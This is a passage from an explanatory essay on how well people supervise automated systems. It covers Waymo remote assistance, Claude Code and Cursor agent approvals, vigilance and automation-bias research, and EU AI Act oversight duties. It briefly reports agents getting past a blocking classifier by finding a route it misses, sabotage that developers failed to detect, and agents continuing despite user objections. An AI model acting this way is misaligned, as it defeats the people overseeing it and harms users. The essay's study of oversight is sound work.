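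This arrangement makes a slow connection less dangerous, because remote staff give advice while the car brakes and avoids collisions by itself. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US offices and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be serious if someone were steering it remotely.

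But the car's ability to reject advice is an incomplete safeguard. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A car requests help when its software may not be able to interpret the situation correctly, so the software may also be bad at detecting a wrong answer.

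All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff help their cars, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on people. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistants are safe in combination. That seems right, even if the assistants are not "drivers".

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

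In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence rather than a US one. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complicated emergencies.

The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant depends, like the staffing of a telephone helpline, on how often requests arrive and how long each takes to answer. It is not a fan-out, because nobody supervises 43 cars. If each request took 20 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 210 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars needed an answer once an hour, 50 requests would arrive each minute, and the assistants would be busy about a quarter of the time.

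Now suppose the traffic lights fail across a city with 800 of these cars. Each car drives for two minutes, reaches a junction where it needs advice, and waits there. If answers were instant, the cars would make 400 requests a minute, almost twice what the assistants can handle. Even if all 70 assistants helped only these cars, a queue would grow until each request took about 1 minute and 50 seconds. At any moment, roughly 380 cars would be standing still.

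On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request to a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, and later updated the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts.

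Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Each car was apparently following a sensible rule by sending a request when it was uncertain. The problem was that one power cut made many cars uncertain at once, just as the downpour blinded all five robots in the earlier example.

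Adding assistants would shorten such a queue, but might not clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Somebody has to monitor all the cars on the street together.

### Closed lanes and a police car

A car can also fail to recognise that it needs help. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police slow or hold back the vehicles behind them, often to protect people or clear debris farther ahead. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally acceptable on a freeway, but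 overtaking the police during a traffic break defeats its purpose.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company also paused freeway driving outside California, which affected service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to use ordinary streets.

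The incidents were probably not the result of a single oversight. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones on 18 May, and that restrictions and corrective measures had followed. Engineers had therefore known about this kind of scene for almost six months and had tried to deal with it. Construction zones vary widely, and a closure may consist of a few cones and a parked truck that were not there an hour earlier.

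The public statements do not reveal whether the cars asked for advice before entering the closure. If they did, they got bad advice or no effective help. If they did not, hiring more remote assistants would not have helped, because the software would first have had to recognise that the scene was unusual.

Driverless cars can be very safe on average and still be dangerous in uncommon situations, particularly to construction workers, who have no barrier between themselves and a car that has entered their site. Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers over 127 million miles in the same areas, but that overall figure doesn't show how safe the cars are in those situations.

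The restriction is also a form of control over the cars, although a much slower one than a supervisor's. The regulator could not have stopped the three cars on Route 101, but it could bar Waymo's cars from freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. This limit is set in advance for the whole fleet, and it works even when a car's software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

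### From approving each step to interrupting

Software agents can do many tasks without endangering people nearby, and their users can choose how closely to supervise them. At one extreme, an agent only proposes an action, and a person in the loop decides whether to take it. For example, Wulf and colleagues describe a Salesforce feature that drafts replies to customers, which an employee can edit or send with one click. They also describe workflows in which most steps are automatic but a person stays in the loop by always doing one step, for example because it requires physical work.

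By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action, which keeps the user in the loop. The user can instead turn on automatic approval, let the agent edit files and run commands, and interrupt if something looks wrong. This puts the user on the loop, at least for actions they can stop or undo in time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for those with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.

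Anthropic's explanation is that new users control the agent through approvals and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but more frequent interruptions do not show that supervision improved. A user who refuses an action at an approval prompt may be as attentive as one who interrupts the same action later. In Anthropic's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not measure what share of harmful actions users missed, but the sabotage experiment described earlier suggests it could be large.

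The comparison between new and experienced users includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning, so the results don't show that practice alone would make an average user switch to automatic approval.

The agent can also start an exchange, as a Waymo car does. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 11 percent of stops were to ask for approval before an action. These questions help only if the agent asks them at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not.

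Long periods without human input were still rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from at least about 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October and January. A user cannot realistically watch every line of a 45-minute turn and may instead check the result at the end. That works if the agent has only edited files that the user can restore, but not if it has already emailed a customer.

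Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73 percent had some human involvement and that 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, so interrupting the agent afterwards would have been too late. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex, where approving every step takes more work.

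All of these figures come from one company's models, and Claude itself classified the actions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They also could not see everything customers had built around the models, so a person may have later reviewed actions that seemed unsupervised. They could not always tell real actions from tests. The study is better evidence of how people use Claude Code than of how well people supervise agents in general.

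Some companies now use a program to review actions that aren't automatically approved before involving the user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, automatically approves many commands because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage. A model called a classifier reviews actions that need more judgement and allows or blocks them. In 2026 it was blocking about 4 percent of those it reviewed. When it blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and can try a safer approach, so users were interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats in this mode.

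Fewer interruptions leave the user more attention for each one. But the user may now see only the cases that the classifier catches and the agent can't work around. When a blocked agent tries again, it may find a safer way to do the task, or one whose danger the classifier doesn't recognise. Cursor's figures count only blocks and interruptions, so they don't show which of these happened. To find out, Cursor would have to check a sample of the actions that the classifier allowed.

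## How well do people supervise machines that rarely need them?

A classifier that settles routine questions, like Cursor's, leaves the user with fewer but harder cases and less practice at handling them. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator gets whatever the designer could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong. She then explains why automation makes that job harder:

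1. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
2. It requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People gain this by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often.
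3. It requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build one. Someone who has to take over immediately cannot do that.
4. Watching does not keep the operator ready, because nobody can pay attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms have to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.
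5. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster and considers more factors. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.
6. The operator usually takes over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also passes on a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have.

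Engineers call the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) divides it into lapses of attention, over-trust, lost situation awareness and lost skill. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Lapses of attention

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to look for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In 1948 he published an experiment in which people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double steps.

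According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Many later experiments found a similar decline, at least half of which occurred in the first 15 minutes.

Observers who report fewer signals have not necessarily become worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a fault from normal behaviour, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting one. Sensitivity, *d*′, depends on the share of faults they report (*H*) and the share of normal events they wrongly report as faults (*F*):

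*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier to calculate the chance of acting in time. Suppose a supervisor at first reports 84 percent of faults and 16 percent of normal events, which gives a *d*′ of 2. An hour later the figures are 69 percent and 7 percent. The supervisor now misses almost twice as many faults, but *d*′ is still 2. They can tell faults from normal events as well as before, but have become more reluctant to report a fault.

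In 1963 one pair of researchers attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, and another pair to lower sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes this dispute, which is still open, and adds a third possibility, that observers stop looking at the display or start thinking about something else. The cause matters to a designer because a clearer signal can improve sensitivity but does little for someone who is looking elsewhere. A stricter criterion may be partly reasonable, because observers learn during the session how rare the signals are.

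The decline does not always happen. In several experiments in the 1960s, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they still missed many signals. Other researchers found that watching three displays instead of one made the decline worse, and nobody has fully explained why the results differ.

### Over-trust

People can also miss a fault because they have stopped checking a machine that seems to work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 people, who each completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

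After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught them very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that participants with several tasks could have detected the malfunctions but gave their attention to the work that seemed to need it more. A supervisor with nothing else to do may therefore perform well for half an hour, but employers have a strong incentive to assign that supervisor more work or more machines.

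Over-trust can also lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) reports an experiment in which people searched for targets with or without cues displayed in a headset. Without cues, they were right 65 percent of the time. When an arrow pointed to the target, they were right 89 percent of the time, but when the arrow was wrong, their accuracy fell to 13 percent.

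Following the arrow can still make sense on average. If these accuracies hold whatever the arrow's reliability *p*, people do better with it than without it when 89*p* + 13(1 − *p*) > 65, or when it is right more than about 68 percent of the time. But a supervisor is there for the cases when the machine is wrong, and in those cases people did far worse with the arrow than without it.

In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

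### Losing track of the situation

An attentive and suitably sceptical supervisor may still not understand what the machine is doing. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The crew had not noticed the problem, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before they regained control. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

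In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an expert system helped them make decisions and then failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

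Drivers also need time to resume control. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and typically a second or two longer if they had been reading than if they had been watching the road. At that speed a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

The drivers faced no emergency, so these times show how long they take at their own pace, not how fast they can react. The times also measure when drivers took the controls, which may be before they understood the traffic. The wide range still matters to a designer because a warning that gives the average driver enough time may come too late for the slowest.

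In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but it reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the machine failed.

### Losing the skill

An hour-long experiment cannot show whether a skill fades over years, so this part of Bainbridge's argument has less direct evidence. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well despite years of using automation, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. These results are some evidence against Bainbridge's first step and for her second and third.

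In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues raised a similar concern about doctors. Before four Polish centres introduced AI assistance, their doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the figure for colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4 percent. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the difference, because the study was a before-and-after comparison and not an experiment.

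In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to software agents, arguing that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and developers become less familiar with their code because they did not write it. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never gain the expertise to correct it. Much of the paper's evidence on skill concerns people who use AI to write or study, so it is stronger evidence that skill is lost than of how fast supervisors lose it.

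### People supervising AI agents

Companies already depend heavily on such supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, one of the most detailed recent experiments, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each, with a coding agent to do the programming. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

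Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28 percent) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second. They were usually confident even when they were wrong. Of the 43 failed silent-defect tasks for which they rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34.

People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects.

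Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. If skill in the underlying task helps people catch mistakes, losing it would be particularly harmful for a supervisor.

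These participants were in the loop because they had to accept each piece of work before moving on. Their task was easier than live supervision in one respect, since they did not have to notice a problem while the agent was running or stop it in time. They still missed most of the silent defects. Similarly, 94 percent of developers in the earlier experiment failed to detect an agent's sabotage.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, describes an agent from the company Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, so the check blocked legitimate users and let in everyone else. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

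People who notice a machine's mistake cannot always stop it. In 25 of 42 cases where people failed to regain control of less autonomous agents, the agent received the user's objection but carried on or made matters worse.

### Can a person make the result worse?

A supervisor who misses most faults could still be worth having if they did no harm, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that such supervisors are harmless. The paper combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

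On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The combination did better than people alone, by 0.64. The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Group of results | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
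|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19, not statistically significant |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the last two rows. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

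Wilson and colleagues fairly use the meta-analysis to criticise the assumption that a human in the loop guarantees better results. They also infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this does not follow, because a better AI can improve the results of the human and AI together while widening the gap between those results and the AI's results alone.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about live supervision. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These people were in the loop and considered every case, so the results do not show whether a supervisor would notice one bad decision among thousands, intervene in time or remember how to take over. The experiments also measured average performance, and a supervisor employed to prevent a rare disaster might be worth having even if they slightly lowered average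 accuracy.

The finding about overrides does carry over. When a machine is better than its supervisor at a decision, a supervisor who overrides it freely may introduce more errors than they remove. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so this probably applies to more tasks now than it did in the experiments.

Researchers also disagree about how pessimistic to be. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. The typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. With feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and without feedback they did worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different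 from zero. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

### Which remedies work?

#### Breaks and feedback

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention, while urging people to be more attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline. This evidence supports rotating supervisors more than telling them to concentrate. But a new supervisor needs time to understand the situation, so very frequent rotation could leave the machine with supervisors who don't yet understand it. Feedback is hard to provide when faults are rare, because supervisors may never learn what they missed.

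#### Keeping people partly active

Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate moving targets on a screen at ten levels of automation. During two of the four 10-minute trials, the automation failed three times and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In normal operation, students eliminated the most targets when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped choose the strategy.

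Endsley and Kaber's fuller report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Automation that improved normal performance could therefore make recovery harder, so a designer has to decide which matters more.

Keeping people involved can also worsen performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's.

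#### Monitoring the supervisor's attention

A camera can detect a supervisor who is asleep or watching television, as the operator in Tempe was. Detecting someone who looks without thinking is harder. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their pulse and breathing with a watch, but neither set of measurements reliably showed who would fix a silent defect. People who fixed one spent 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent for people who fixed none, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A monitoring system that treated inactivity as inattention would have rated the people who fixed defects as less attentive.

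#### Practice drills

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Such practice directly addresses the loss of skill and can also help with detection. In one experiment, people who had practised for several hundred trials, until they recognised a signal almost automatically, showed no decline in detection during a watch.

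Drills cannot cover faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than particular responses. Drills also do less to reduce over-trust. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent people from following a machine's bad advice.

#### Inserting test faults

If people miss faults because faults are rare, a manager could insert artificial ones. Some evidence supports this idea. Observers detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent, and those who train with frequent signals do better later, even if signals become rare.

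More frequent targets may improve detection mostly by making people more willing to report one. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2 to 36 percent. As targets became more common, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

The extra alertness may also fade quickly. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from only six people, and across all the tasks, seeing a visible failure first made no difference.

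Bainbridge thought making the computer fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. A supervisor might also mistake a real fault for a test. It would be safer to insert faults into recordings or a simulator, then tell supervisors which ones they missed. This would also give them feedback that real faults are too rare to provide.

#### Displaying intent and uncertainty

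Displays that recommend actions seem riskier than those that only show what is happening. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes an experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which people using an imperfect aid did better when it gave only status information than when it recommended decisions. In the headset experiment, accuracy fell from 89 percent when the arrow was right to 13 percent when it was wrong. With an icon that did not point to a location, accuracy fell less, from 80 to 43 percent.

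Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly improved how well people and machines performed together. Berger and colleagues found that explanations were associated with better performance when people also got feedback (+0.30) and with worse performance when they did not (−0.31). This makes sense if people have to learn when to believe a machine's explanations. The positive figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain.

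A good measure of a machine's uncertainty can reduce how much of its work people have to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. The second system may have needed less review because it was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

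All these studies concern advice on separate cases, so they are weak evidence about displays that show a moving machine's next action, such as the delivery robot's announcement that it will cross a road.

### Frequent faults in the laboratory, rare ones at work

Researchers need enough faults to measure how people respond, so their machines fail much more often than most real ones.

| Setting | How often the supervisor had something to catch |
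|---|---|
| Typical early vigilance experiments | About 30 signals an hour |
| Kaber and Endsley's failure trials | 3 failures in 10 minutes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' coding tasks | 4 of 6 tasks |
| AI control at the Yokkaichi plant | No manual takeover in 35 days |

People are worse at detecting signals when signals are rarer, so the laboratory results probably overstate how well supervisors would do at work. Averages over many failures can also hide what happens at the first one, before the supervisor has seen the machine go wrong. If a system fails once in several years, the first failure is the only one most of its supervisors will face.

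Other differences favour real supervisors. Many experiments test students who have known the task for an hour and lose nothing if they fail. Plant operators have years of experience, colleagues to consult, alarms, and a separate safety system in case they miss something. Experience and motivation do not always prevent lapses, as the wartime radar observers showed, but alarms and safety systems can make a lapse much less dangerous.

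Testing supervisors with realistically rare faults would be very expensive. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, observing 30 failures takes 30,000 hours of supervision, or about 17 years of one person's full-time work. Companies with many supervisors accumulate that much experience quickly, and their records could provide better evidence than another short experiment. But these records are likely to omit faults that nobody noticed and that caused no harm, so companies would also have to check a sample of the periods in which their supervisors reported nothing.

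## What makes the power to intervene real, and who answers when it fails?

A supervisor who misses most of a machine's faults can still be on the loop, because the causal definition requires only that they could have intervened. Baum and Laux require more of what they call a human overseer, who must also be prepared for the job and able to intervene well enough to substantially reduce the machine's risks.

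Baum and Laux admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". They also want the overseer's judgement to be at least partly independent of the machine. In their example, a clinician who supervises a warning system in an intensive care unit has learned, through long use, to recognise danger partly from the system's predictions. The clinician can still override the system, but if it overlooks a certain kind of patient, the clinician may too.

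### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the machine or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
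- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

How fully each condition must be met depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

Someone who hits the stop button by reflex as a robot is about to injure a worker still has self-control, because self-control does not require slow deliberation. But Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The fault may then lie with the job rather than the person.

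Employers also influence supervisors' intentions. A personnel manager who must both invite only the best candidates and correct unfair rankings has a reason to neglect the corrections, because they involve inviting candidates who appear weaker. Making supervisors explain their decisions may keep them attentive. But if they have to file a report only when they override the machine, they may let a bad decision stand to avoid the paperwork.

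### A stop button and a green light

Suppose the owner of the water tank replaces the operator's screen with a green light, which shows only that the controller is running. The gauge sticks while the valve is open, so the water keeps rising, but the light stays green. The operator is rested, well trained and watching the light. They have 250 seconds to press the stop button as the water climbs from 3 metres to the rim, but they can't tell from the light that they need to.

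This operator has causal power, self-control and good intentions, but no epistemic access. Closer attention would not help, because the light contains no information about the water. Closing the valve as a precaution whenever they felt uneasy would not help either, because a tank at 2 metres would run dry in 1,000 seconds if the valve stayed closed.

A second gauge with its own display would solve this problem, but the other conditions could still fail. If the wire from the button to the valve is broken, the operator has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". An operator who has been awake for 24 hours may lack self-control, and one who earns a bonus for every week without a stoppage may hesitate to press the button. A visitor to the control room would see the same operator, display and button in every case.

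Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. The operator with the green light is therefore not responsible for the flood. The owner may be responsible if they knew what the light did not show and could have installed a gauge. Several people can be responsible for the same failure. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ from theirs and from one another.

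### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets similar requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

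The article's fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do. The table matches each clause to Sterz and colleagues' conditions and applies it to the operator with the green light, as if the tank's controller were a high-risk AI system.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Condition | The operator with the green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Cannot detect the stuck gauge |
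| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Epistemic access and self-control | May be aware, but has nothing to check the controller against |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access | Sees no output to interpret |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | Can close the valve |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power and self-control | Can stop it, but the tank may then run dry |

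A system with a working stop button can therefore still fail to comply with the article. But the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every measure. Sterz and colleagues also point out that it never mentions the system's input. This omission matters in the tank example, where "open the valve" would be a sensible output if the water were at 2 metres, and the fault lies in the reading.

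Clause (b) is probably the weakest, because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of over-reliance, and psychologists have found that training and instructions do not reliably prevent over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a provider warns every overseer about over-reliance, a deployer could still give each of them too many cases to check.

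Under the Act as enacted in 2024, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk. Neither article directly addresses the overseer's intentions.

Baum and Laux interpret oversight under Article 14 as on-the-loop control. The article's fifth paragraph adds an in-the-loop rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control.

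#### When it applies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other products covered by certain EU safety laws.

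The new regulation also stops Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has yet to write these rules, which will cover factory robots.

Systems already on the market can avoid the rules for longer. If a company first sells a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling that program to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

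### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with serious effects on a person that are "based solely on automated processing". As worded, the restriction depends on whether a human took part, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act depends on whether the human could oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux observe that Article 22 seems to call for a human in the loop, but that an effective supervisor on the loop may protect people better than a human in the loop who approves everything.

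Suppose a lender's software rejects 400 loan applications a day. An employee who has to confirm every rejection in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If the rejections instead take effect automatically and the employee can reverse them, the employee could spend 24 minutes on each of the 20 most doubtful cases. The second arrangement may catch more mistakes if the lender can identify the doubtful cases. But the other 380 rejections would be fully automated decisions, which Article 22 restricts.

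In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. A lender therefore cannot assume that the article is irrelevant just because an employee uses the score to make the final decision.

Involving a human in a decision can remove the GDPR's extra protections for automated decisions. This gives companies a reason to involve a human whether or not that person does anything useful. Wilson and colleagues go too far in objecting that people lose the GDPR's protection once a human is involved, because ordinary rights, such as the right to see one's own data, do not depend on how a decision is made.

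### When a supervisor makes a bad system look safe

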